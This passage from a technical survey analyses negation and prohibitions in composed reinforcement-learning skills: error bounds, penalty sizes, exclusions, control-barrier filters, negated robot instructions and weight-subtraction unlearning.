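Q_est(s, a) = (Q_A(s, a) − Q_B(s, a))/2

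This reward expresses a trade-off, so an agent will still do B where the reward for A is high enough. It also cancels any running reward that the two skills share. If both skills have a penalty of 0.1 per move, moves in the new task have no penalty, and without discounting the agent has no reason to hurry.

### Never too high in ordinary reinforcement learning

Without entropy regularisation, the estimate can be too low but never too high. The proof works by evaluating A's optimal policy on the new task. *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2016) likewise evaluates one task's optimal policy under another task's reward.

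Let W_B(s) be the total that A's policy earns under B's reward. On the new task, A's policy earns (V_A − W_B)/2. No policy can earn more than V_B under B's reward, so W_B is at most V_B, and therefore

V_new(s) ≥ (V_A(s) − W_B(s))/2 ≥ (V_A(s) − V_B(s))/2

Fixing the first action gives the same result for Q. The argument holds with random dynamics and discounting, as long as the totals are finite. The estimate goes wrong because subtracting V_B amounts to assuming that an agent pursuing A also collects as much of B's reward as any agent could.

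This assumption fails badly in the earlier example, where moving left leads to a junction with exits B and C and moving right leads to exit D. Suppose skill A values B and C equally and D slightly less:

| Exit | Reward for A | Reward for B | Reward for "A but not B" |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.25 |

At zero temperature, both skills have a value of 1 at the junction, so the estimate for moving left is 0. The estimate for moving right is 0.25, which is correct. The agent therefore exits through D for 0.25, although it could have moved left and exited through C for 0.5. V_A = 1 does not show that skill A could get its full reward at C without doing B.

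A positive temperature does not help here. At τ = 0.1, the estimate for left is 0.035 and the true value is 0.431, so the agent goes left 10% of the time instead of 86%. The estimate is higher for right than for left at every temperature. V_B at the junction is at least 0.5, the default behaviour's average, so the estimate for left is at most 0.25. The true value of left is always above 0.25, because the default behaviour already earns that much there.

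Putting more weight on "not B" makes the mistake worse. With the reward r_A − w r_B, the zero-temperature estimates are 1 − w for left and 0.9 − 0.4w for right. The agent goes left only if w is below 1/6, although left is the better move for every positive w.

The household robot can behave as its owner wants even when its estimates are wrong. In the task "the garage but not the kitchen", with γ = 0.9 and τ = 0, moves earn nothing, parking in the garage earns 0.5 and parking in the kitchen earns −0.5. The best plan from the hall is to drive through the kitchen and park in the garage, which has a value of 0.405. The estimates are −0.090 for moving to the kitchen and −0.073 for moving to the garden, so the robot takes the longer route through the garden, which has a value of 0.328. An owner who wanted the robot to stay out of the kitchen might conclude that the method works. Without discounting,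 however, the two estimates tie at −0.05, and the robot might take either route.

### Too high or too low at positive temperature

With entropy regularisation, the error can have either sign. In this example, τ = 1 and a state has two exits that the reference policy chooses equally often. Skill B earns 1 at the first exit and 0 at the second. The table gives the state's value under two versions of skill A.

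| | A earns 2 and 0 | A earns 0 and 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate, (V_A − V_B)/2 | 0.407 | −0.310 |
| True value | 0.281 | −0.219 |
| Error from averaging | +0.246 | +0.029 |
| Error from negating V_B | −0.120 | −0.120 |
| Total error | +0.126 | −0.091 |

The estimate combines two approximations that err in opposite directions. −V_B underestimates the value of the reversed skill by 0.240 in this state, and half of that error enters the estimate. Averaging gives too high a value, as it did for "and". The averaging error is the larger of the two when A strongly prefers the exit that "not B" avoids, because the tasks then conflict. When A is indifferent, there is little conflict and the negation error is larger.

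In ordinary reinforcement learning, the proof above guarantees that the averaging error never exceeds the error from negation. The KL penalty removes this guarantee. V_A includes the penalty that A's policy incurs, but subtracting V_B adds B's penalty back, so the two partly cancel, while a real agent still incurs its own penalty in full.

Hunt and colleagues store an entropy term with every reward when they extend successor features to entropy-regularised agents. They assume that the weights on the tasks add up to one, so the combined value counts this term once. With weights of 1/2 and −1/2, the term would drop out. To evaluate A's policy on "A but not B" with these weights, an agent would have to store the entropy term separately from the rewards.

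The skills' policies determine the sign of the error in a single state. The soft value of Q_est works out as

(V_A − V_B)/2 + τ log Σ π₀(a) √(π_A(a)/π_B(a))

For a plain average, the corresponding sum is Σ √(π_A(a) π_B(a)), which never exceeds 1, so the average is never too low. With a ratio of two policies, the sum can exceed 1, and in the two versions above it is 0.88 and 1.10. The estimate is never too low if the sum is at most 1 in every state, and never too high if the sum is at least 1 in every state. In a larger problem, the sum will often be above 1 in some states and below 1 in others.

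The correction in Adamczyk and colleagues' reward-shaping paper works for any function of the skills, including a difference, so an agent can still learn the exact error. The correction's reward for each action is the discounted average of the logarithmic term at the next state. The bounds that Adamczyk and colleagues published in 2024 hold for any estimate, so they also apply here, but they can be as loose as they were for a reversed task.

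### Repairing the lower bound

The proof for ordinary reinforcement learning needs only one extra term to cover positive temperatures. Take the reward r_A − r_B first, without the factor of one half. Let G_A and G_B be the total rewards of a run under the two skills' reward functions, averaged over runs of A's policy. Let K_A be the total KL divergence of A's policy from the reference policy over the run, with the same discounting as the rewards. Then

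- V_A = E[G_A] − τK_A, because A's policy is optimal for A,
- V_B ≥ E[G_B] − τK_A, because A's policy is one of the policies available for B, and
- V_(A−B) ≥ E[G_A] − E[G_B] − τK_A, because it is also available for the new task.

Rearranging the second line gives E[G_B] ≤ V_B + τK_A. Substituting this and the first line into the third gives

V_(A−B) ≥ V_A − V_B − τK_A

For the halved reward, the same steps give (V_A − V_B)/2 − τK_A. The deduction, τK_A, stays the same because halving the rewards doesn't change the temperature. The next table applies this formula to the version in which A earns 2 and 0.

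| Temperature τ | Estimate | True value | Repaired lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.500 | 0.431 | 0.431 |
| 0.5 | 0.473 | 0.310 | 0.171 |
| 1 | 0.407 | 0.281 | 0.079 |
| 5 | 0.287 | 0.256 | 0.189 |

The overestimate can lead an agent to choose the worse option. At τ = 1, an agent choosing between this state and an exit with a guaranteed reward of 0.35 would prefer this state, although its true value is 0.281.

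If the reference policy gives every available action a probability of at least p, each step adds at most log(1/p) to K_A. The deduction therefore disappears as τ goes to 0, which recovers the ordinary result. At higher temperatures, the agent has to learn K_A, and it can do so by evaluating A's policy with the divergence at each step as the reward. This requires learning one extra function per skill, whereas Hunt and colleagues' correction for averages requires one per pair of skills.

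The deduction is often larger than necessary, because A's policy usually performs poorly on B and the second line of the proof leaves out this shortfall. Including it adds back (τ/2) times the KL divergence of A's policy from B's policy, in the halved task. The original estimate is therefore a lower bound wherever A's policy diverges at least twice as much from B's policy as from the reference policy. Skills that favour opposing actions tend to satisfy this condition, unlike skills that favour the same actions.

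The proof also works with the agent's default behaviour in place of A's policy. The default behaviour incurs no penalty, so if U_A is its value under A's reward, (U_A − V_B)/2 is also a lower bound. In the table's example, this bound is 0.190 at τ = 1, which is tighter than 0.079, but only 0.035 at τ = 0.1. An agent that has both functions can use the higher bound in each state.

### Which logical expressions have a bound

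The closure theorem of Adamczyk and colleagues covers applying one operation after another. It requires that the outer function never decrease and that both functions belong to the same class. "Or" and "not" belong to the convex class, which gives lower bounds, and "and" belongs to the concave class, which gives upper bounds.

The theorem therefore covers "A or not B", whose reward is the larger of r_A and −r_B. Negation comes first, and the maximum that follows never decreases, so

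Q(s, a) ≥ max(Q_A(s, a), −Q_B(s, a))

This also follows directly from the new reward, which is never below r_A or −r_B. The value of the new task is therefore at least that of A and at least that of the reversed B, and the value of the reversed B is at least −Q_B.

It does not cover "A and not B", whose reward is the smaller of r_A and −r_B. The true value of this task is at most the smaller of Q_A and the value of the reversed B. The agent has only −Q_B, which is a lower bound on the value of the reversed B. The smaller of Q_A and −Q_B may therefore be higher or lower than the true value.

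Both kinds of error occur even in ordinary reinforcement learning. In the left/right example, the reward for "A and not B" is −1 at exit B, 0 at C and −0.4 at D. The formula gives −1 for moving left, while the true value is 0, so the agent again leaves by D. The opposite error occurs in a corridor with two steps and no choices, where the first step earns 1 for A and 0 for B, and the second earns 0 for A and −1 for B. Both Q_A and −Q_B are 1 at the start, so the formula gives 1. The smaller of A's reward and B's negated reward is 0 at each step, so the true value is 0.

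The difference (r_A − r_B)/2 avoids this second problem because it is linear, so the total of the differences along a path equals the difference of the totals. As with negation, only the last of Adamczyk and colleagues' three conditions needs checking. Without entropy regularisation, the difference meets the convex version of it:

(max Q_A − max Q_B)/2 ≤ max (Q_A − Q_B)/2

Their framework therefore also gives the lower bound, and an upper bound that requires the learned function C. They list only sums with positive weights, for which the inequality is reversed. At positive temperature, the difference belongs to neither class, because in the two-exit state it violates the convex condition when A's rewards are 2 and 0 and the concave condition when A earns nothing.

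Adamczyk and colleagues (2024) describe two other sets of two-sided bounds, both for ordinary reinforcement learning. Nemecek and Parr's bounds cover only positive weights, while Kim and colleagues' cover linear combinations in general. Both sets require the agent to learn successor features.

The conflict between the error directions disappears if the agent learns "not B" as a separate skill. "A and not B" is then an ordinary conjunction, and averaging the two skills can only overestimate values in the average-reward task. In a test on a real robot arm, Haarnoja and colleagues trained an avoidance skill on its own reward, for staying clear of an obstacle and moving towards the target block, instead of negating a skill for hitting the obstacle. In ten attempts each, the avoidance skill never stacked the blocks, and the stacking skill stacked them in 30% of attempts but hit the obstacle every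 time. The combined policy avoided the obstacle and stacked the blocks every time. Because the avoidance skill also moved the arm towards the block, the two skills had much of their motion in common, which favours averaging.

In a deterministic world, the slice selection of Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also removes the conflict. In their method, "A and not B" means the desired goals of A minus those of B. If the desired goals are 2 and 3 for A, and 1 and 2 for B, the agent takes the universal slice for goal 3 and the empty slice for every other goal, and the result is exact.

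## Ways to build a prohibition into composed skills

An owner who tells the household robot never to enter the kitchen wants it to stay out whatever else it is doing. None of the formulas so far ensures this. Acting on −Q keeps the agent away from places where B is possible, estimates for "A but not B" can favour the wrong action, and goal-by-goal values control only where a run ends. The designer has to add the prohibition another way, most obviously with a large penalty.

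### What a penalty leaves behind

Suppose an agent chooses between an allowed action and a forbidden one whose value is lower by P, and its reference policy picks each half the time. The optimal policy then picks the forbidden action with probability

1/(1 + exp(P/τ))

This is never zero for a finite P, and the risk adds up over a series of such choices.

| P divided by τ | Chance per choice | Chance over 1,000 choices | Chance over a million choices |
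|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 in 149 | 99.9% | Almost certain |
| 10 | 1 in 22,000 | 4.4% | Almost certain |
| 13.8 | 1 in a million | 0.1% | 63% |
| 20 | 1 in 485 million | 0.0002% | 0.2% |

To keep the total risk of a violation over n choices below a small number δ, P must be about τ log(n/δ). For a million choices and a total risk of one in a million, this is 27.6τ. The required P grows slowly, so a penalty can make violations very rare if the designer knows the temperature and the number of choices. But P is the net difference in value, so the penalty must also cancel whatever the agent gains by breaking the rule. P can be smaller if the reference policy rarely picks the forbidden action. If it does so only once in a thousand times, a P of 6.9τ reduces the risk to one in a million per choice.

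In ordinary reinforcement learning, a large enough finite penalty removes the risk completely, because the agent always takes the best action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) works out how large it must be. An agent that reaches an unsafe state stays there and loses C at every step. An unsafe action leads to such a state within H steps, whatever the agent does afterwards, while a safe action lets it stay safe forever. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, comparing the worst safe future with the best unsafe one gives

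C > 1/γᴴ − 1

With γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 if the harm follows within 10 steps, but about 23,000 if it can take 1,000 steps. This guarantee does not hold at positive temperatures. A penalty just above the threshold may make the safe action only slightly better, and an entropy-regularised agent whose reference policy weights both actions equally would then take the unsafe one almost half the time.

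A designer may not know the right penalty in advance. In *ROSARL* (2023), the agent estimates it during training and receives the current estimate as its reward whenever it reaches an unsafe state, such as lava in a grid.

A bound on value only loosely limits how often the agent breaks the rule. Suppose the composed policy has regret at most ε, each violation incurs a penalty P, and ignoring the rule could add at most g to the agent's other rewards. The average number of violations per run is then at most (g + ε)/P. For the undiscounted robot, the short cut through the kitchen saves two moves, so g is 0.2 at zero temperature. If ε is 0.3 and P is 5, the robot might enter the kitchen in one run in ten. Guaranteeing one in a million this way would require a penalty of 500,000. Even that may not work, because bounds like those of Adamczyk and colleagues tend to grow with the range of the rewards,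 so a larger penalty also increases ε.

### Excluding a state exactly

A prohibition holds with certainty only if the penalty for breaking it is infinite. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) describes this as the usual way to require a system to stay within an allowed set with probability one. In a linearly solvable problem, a reward of minus infinity gives the forbidden state a desirability of zero. The optimal probability of entering a state is proportional to its desirability, so the agent never enters the forbidden one. The path formula still works. Default runs that break the rule contribute nothing to the average, and the optimal policy divides all its probability among the rest.

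The designer can instead remove moves into the kitchen from the reference policy, because Todorov's agent can never make a move that has zero probability under its passive dynamics.

In either case, the agent has to solve the problem again, because the old values of other places account for routes through the forbidden one. The next table compares three ways to keep the household robot out of the kitchen on its way from the hall to the garage, at τ = 0.5 without discounting. The last row uses the original garage skill and only blocks the move into the kitchen when the robot attempts it.

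| Method | Chance of turning back from the garden to the hall | Average number of moves |
|---|---|---|
| Zero desirability in the kitchen, solved again | 17% | 6.1 |
| Kitchen removed from the reference policy, solved again | 34% | 7.7 |
| Original garage skill with the move blocked | 47% | 9.4 |

All three keep the robot out of the kitchen, and the direct route takes four moves. The robot with the blocked move often turns back from the garden because its old values were computed with the short cut open. The first two rows differ because of the KL penalty. Under the original reference policy, a robot in the hall enters the kitchen half the time, so never entering it incurs a penalty of τ log 2, or 0.35, on every visit to the hall. The robot therefore avoids the hall. Removing the kitchen from the reference policy eliminates this penalty.

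Excluding one state can make others unusable. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) deletes the forbidden actions, finds states that now have no actions left, deletes the actions that are certain to lead there, and repeats until nothing changes. The linear equation does this automatically, since a state has zero desirability if all its successors do.

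Noise makes exact exclusion harder for ordinary agents. If every move from the hall had a 1% chance of slipping into the kitchen, every policy starting in the hall would have a value of minus infinity, so careful and reckless policies would be ranked equally. Todorov's agent could cancel the slip for a penalty of only about 0.01τ.

### What composition does to an exclusion

The formula for "or" adds desirabilities with positive weights, so the composite's desirability is zero only where every skill's is zero. Suppose that falling down the cellar stairs ends a run. One skill gives this ending a desirability of 0. Another, trained without the rule, gives it a reward of 0 and therefore a desirability of 1. With equal weights, the composite's desirability there is 0.5, which at τ = 0.1 reduces the infinite penalty to 0.07. If nine of ten equally weighted skills exclude the stairs, the penalty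 is still only 0.23.

This is the correct answer to "A or B", because B permits that ending. A rule that should hold for every task must therefore be built into every skill. If a run can pass through the forbidden state, such as the kitchen, the exclusion is part of the running rewards. The composition theorem then requires all the skills to share it, and "or" preserves it exactly.

A similar rule holds for skills that an agent uses one after another. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) describes a controller that repeatedly picks a skill and runs it for a fixed time. The paper proves that the whole run is safe if every segment is, since joining safe segments adds no unsafe action.

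Negating a skill by subtraction can turn an ending that the skill excludes into a goal. The complement gives each ending a desirability of a + b − z, where z is the ending's desirability under the original skill. An excluded ending has z = 0, so the complement gives it a + b, which is more than any permitted ending gets. Excluding the same ending from the bounding task prevents this, because a + b and z are then both zero for that ending.

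Averaging Q functions keeps an exclusion if any skill has it, since the average of minus infinity and a finite number is minus infinity. For two skills, the averaged policy is proportional to √(π_A π_B), which is zero wherever either policy is zero. However, averaging weakens a finite penalty. If only one of two skills has the penalty and they otherwise agree, averaging halves it, and a one-in-a-million chance of taking the penalised action becomes one in a thousand. If only one of ten skills has the penalty, the chance rises to 20%.

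Exclusions from different skills can also trap the agent. Suppose a corridor leads to a junction with two exits, and skill A excludes one exit while skill B excludes the other. Each skill can still use one exit, so both Q functions give entering the corridor a finite value, and so does their average. But the correct value is minus infinity, because the agent has no permitted action at the junction when both exclusions apply. Haarnoja and colleagues' bound gives no guarantee here, because it depends on the divergence between the two policies, which is infinite at the junction.

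Language models raise the same questions. Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba (2026), in *PoEM*, combine models that researchers have trained on different rewards with a shared KL penalty. If each model is optimal for its reward, the best policy for a weighted sum of the rewards is

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) Π (πₖ(y)/π₀(y))^αₖ

where y is a complete response and αₖ is the weight on reward k. Choosing a whole response is a single decision that ends the episode, so a weight of −1 on one model reverses its reward exactly. But sampling from this formula requires a sum over all possible responses, so Hamidieh and colleagues apply it to one token at a time, which is only an approximation. The logarithm of the ratio for one token equals (Q − V)/τ, so a weight of −1 at this level gives the negated policy, with all its errors.

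Hamidieh and colleagues mostly tested their method on combined rewards and on rewards left out of the original set. On mathematics problems, the composed model's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of that of a model trained directly on the combined reward, and its average response length was within 15 tokens. A prohibition would need the method to predict rare failures that the calibration samples miss, and they have not tested this. A language model normally gives every token a positive probability, so a product of such models can't completely rule out any output.

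*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) trains a "global negative policy" to represent failures shared by several rewards, and includes it in the composition. Removing this policy lowered all the overall scores in a test of tool use. This is evidence that a negative component can help when it is trained for that role, but overall scores do not measure how often any particular failure occurs.

### Training the avoidance skill separately

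Haarnoja and colleagues averaged a stacking robot's task skill with a separately trained avoidance skill, and the robot avoided its obstacle in all ten attempts. The method needs an avoidance reward and extra training, but no experience of the combined task. Its theoretical guarantee covers value, not collisions. Ten attempts without a collision are compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true collision rate of up to 26%. The obstacle was fixed in place, so the experiment did not test whether the skill would avoid one elsewhere.

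Leahy, Mann and Serlin (2023), in *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, add avoidance to the Boolean task algebra. They define two standards for when no route avoids every unwanted region:

- A minimum-violation path crosses as few unwanted regions as possible and treats them all as equally bad.
- A prioritised-safety path avoids one named kind of region completely, then crosses as few of the others as possible.

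Suppose the robot's short route to the garage crosses the kitchen, its long route crosses the garden and the drive, and all three areas are marked as unwanted. Minimum violation sends the robot through the kitchen because that route enters one unwanted area instead of two. If the owner has said "not the kitchen", prioritised safety sends it along the long route.

Leahy and colleagues enforce these standards with a hierarchy of penalties, each larger than the one below by a factor of at least the longest detour the agent might need. With a penalty of 0.1 per step and a factor of 20, the penalties are:

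| Event | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Ordinary step | 0.1 |
| Step in an unwanted region | 2 |
| Step in the region to avoid | 40 |
| Finishing at the chosen goal when it does not satisfy the task | 40 |
| Finishing anywhere other than the chosen goal | 800 |

The factor is the number of extra steps the agent will accept to avoid a region. These finite penalties can keep the agent out entirely because it always takes the best action. At a positive temperature, some risk of entering would remain.

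How the agent can negate a skill depends on which standard it must meet. Leahy and colleagues prove that computing the complement by subtraction for each goal preserves minimum violation. Subtraction can't provide prioritised safety, because learning to reach the kitchen doesn't teach the agent which routes avoid it. The agent has to learn "not the kitchen" as a separate task, with the larger penalty for crossing the kitchen.

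Even then, combining several such skills can fail, because each skill stores the best route to each goal under its own rule, and the best route under two rules together may be in neither skill. The agent can then go back and forth forever. To rule this out, Leahy and colleagues assume either that the agent uses only one negated skill at a time, or that it knows how many unwanted regions a safe path must cross and stores more routes. Their proofs also assume deterministic dynamics and exact values.

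They demonstrated the method in a grid world, a version of the coloured-objects video game and a physics simulation with continuous actions. In the simulation, the agent went to the nearest sphere that was not purple. With continuous actions, the subtraction does not directly give a policy, so they trained every negated task separately. Prioritised safety was not available in this setting. The evidence is mainly example paths from the best of four training runs. They found that the penalties made training harder, and introduced them only after the agent could reach its goals.

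Choosing a permitted object is easier than avoiding a forbidden one. In *Compositional Instruction Following with Language Models and Reinforcement Learning*, Cohen, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2025) used a language model to translate instructions into logical expressions, which were used to combine the values for each goal. Their 162 tasks included "pick up a box that is not yellow". The agent succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 80% for a system without composition after the same number of training steps. Cohen and colleagues mention "Don't start the oven" as a possible instruction, but their tasks specify only which object to pick up.

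### Correcting the composed action

Another approach is to change the composed controller's proposed action if it would break the rule. Song, Wan and colleagues (2021) did this in *Generalization of Safe Optimal Control Actions on Networked Multi-Agent Systems* with simulated drones whose controllers came from linearly solvable problems.

Their filter uses a control barrier function, a quantity h that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast h may fall, and the limit becomes stricter as h approaches zero, so a drone must slow its approach as it nears an obstacle. Among the actions that satisfy this limit, the filter picks the one closest to the proposed action. If a drone starts in a suitable part of the safe region and some action always satisfies the limit, their theorem guarantees that the drone stays safe with probability one, even with random disturbances.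 The designer needs a barrier function for each obstacle and a model of the dynamics and noise.

Without the filter, obstacles only added a high running cost. In ten runs with a team of three drones, all three reached their targets, but one drone hit an obstacle in some runs. In ten runs with the filter, every drone kept the required distance.

Song and colleagues then sent a team of five drones to a new target between two others by mixing the safe controllers for those two. The limit on h is linear in the action, so a mixture with positive weights that sum to one satisfies it if all its components do. Song and colleagues also filtered the mixture. The drones avoided the obstacles but missed the target by a small, acceptable distance. They attribute the error partly to value functions that change with time and a composite controller that does not respond to the drones' new positions.

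The linear argument does not extend to a complement computed by subtraction, because a combination with a negative weight can violate a limit that both components satisfy. Filtering the final action is then essential.

A softer form of correction steers the policy towards obeying the rule. Zoellner, Manganaris and Paleja (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guidance for Action-Only Diffusion Policies with World Models*, applied it to a robot policy that generates actions by gradually removing noise. They express the rule in a temporal logic, use a separate learned model to predict the results of the planned actions, and adjust the plan to satisfy the rule better. The policy needs no retraining. In a task where a simulated robot moves a can, the share of runs that broke the rule fell from over 80% to 4%, and the robot still completed the task every time.

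### Negation in instructions and in weights

Many recent robot policies have no separate value function to negate. A vision-language-action model, for example, produces movements directly from camera images and a written instruction. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, tested such models on instructions like "Give me a tool, except the knife". A run counted as a success only if the robot completed the task and respected the exclusion.

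The model π0.5, trained only on positive instructions, succeeded in simulation on 92.77% of positive instructions but only 2.60% of negated ones. When another model rewrote each negated instruction as a positive one, success on negated instructions rose to 55.70%. Li and colleagues then added small trainable layers and paired each negated instruction with positive ones that satisfied it, such as "pick up the hamburger" for "any food except the chips". This raised success on negated instructions to 88.45%, almost the same as with training on demonstrations of negated tasks, and took 4.6 hours instead of 180.

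On a real robot arm, success on negated instructions rose from 31 to 222 out of 250 attempts. Success on positive instructions was 227 out of 250, so many of the remaining failures may be ordinary mistakes in handling objects, but the success rate does not separate these from violations. The negation is in the instruction, and the training teaches the model to choose a permitted alternative, so this negation is closer to a complement than to a prohibition.

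In *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to remove skills from a model trained on ten. They took a copy of the base model trained on one skill, calculated how its weights had changed, and subtracted a multiple of that change from the ten-skill model's weights. The subtraction takes less than a second and needs no new data, but someone must first train the single-skill copy.

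Subtracting weights does not turn the value function Q into −Q, because a network's outputs are not a linear function of its weights. It also does not change the sign of any reward. A success rate of zero means that the robot fails at the old task, but not necessarily that it avoids the outcome. The experiment is therefore a useful comparison, but it does not test the theory of composition.

At the standard strength, subtraction suppressed five of the ten skills, each time leaving the others partly working. It failed to suppress three, and removing either of the remaining two also disabled every other skill. Wang and colleagues then chose a strength for each of the five suppressible skills and ran 20 tests per skill from new starting positions.

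| Skill removed | Success at that skill | Average performance kept by the other nine | Success at the worst affected skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 78% | 35% |
| 2 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 3 | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| 5 | 0% | 65% | 0% |
| 6 | 0% | 4% | 0% |

All five edits would pass a test of only the removed skill. Removing several skills at once worked worse. When Wang and colleagues subtracted three or more, the robot failed at every task they tested.

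The suppression was also easy to undo. After 250 steps of retraining on skill 0, the edited model was back to 85% success, while a model that had never learned the skill was still at zero. This suggests the edit hid the skill instead of erasing it, although Wang and colleagues tested only one skill with one training run.

Methods that retrain the model can protect the other skills better, but they need data on those skills. For skill 0, the best of the three retraining methods that Wang and colleagues tried left the other nine skills with an average success rate of 88%, compared with 74% after subtraction and 93% before any edit. Ranjan and Polyzou (2026) found a similar trade-off in *VLA-Forget*. When they left out the part of the training objective that protects other skills, the forgetting score rose from 93 to 95 and the violation score fell from 5 to 4, but the retention score fell from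 91 to 80.
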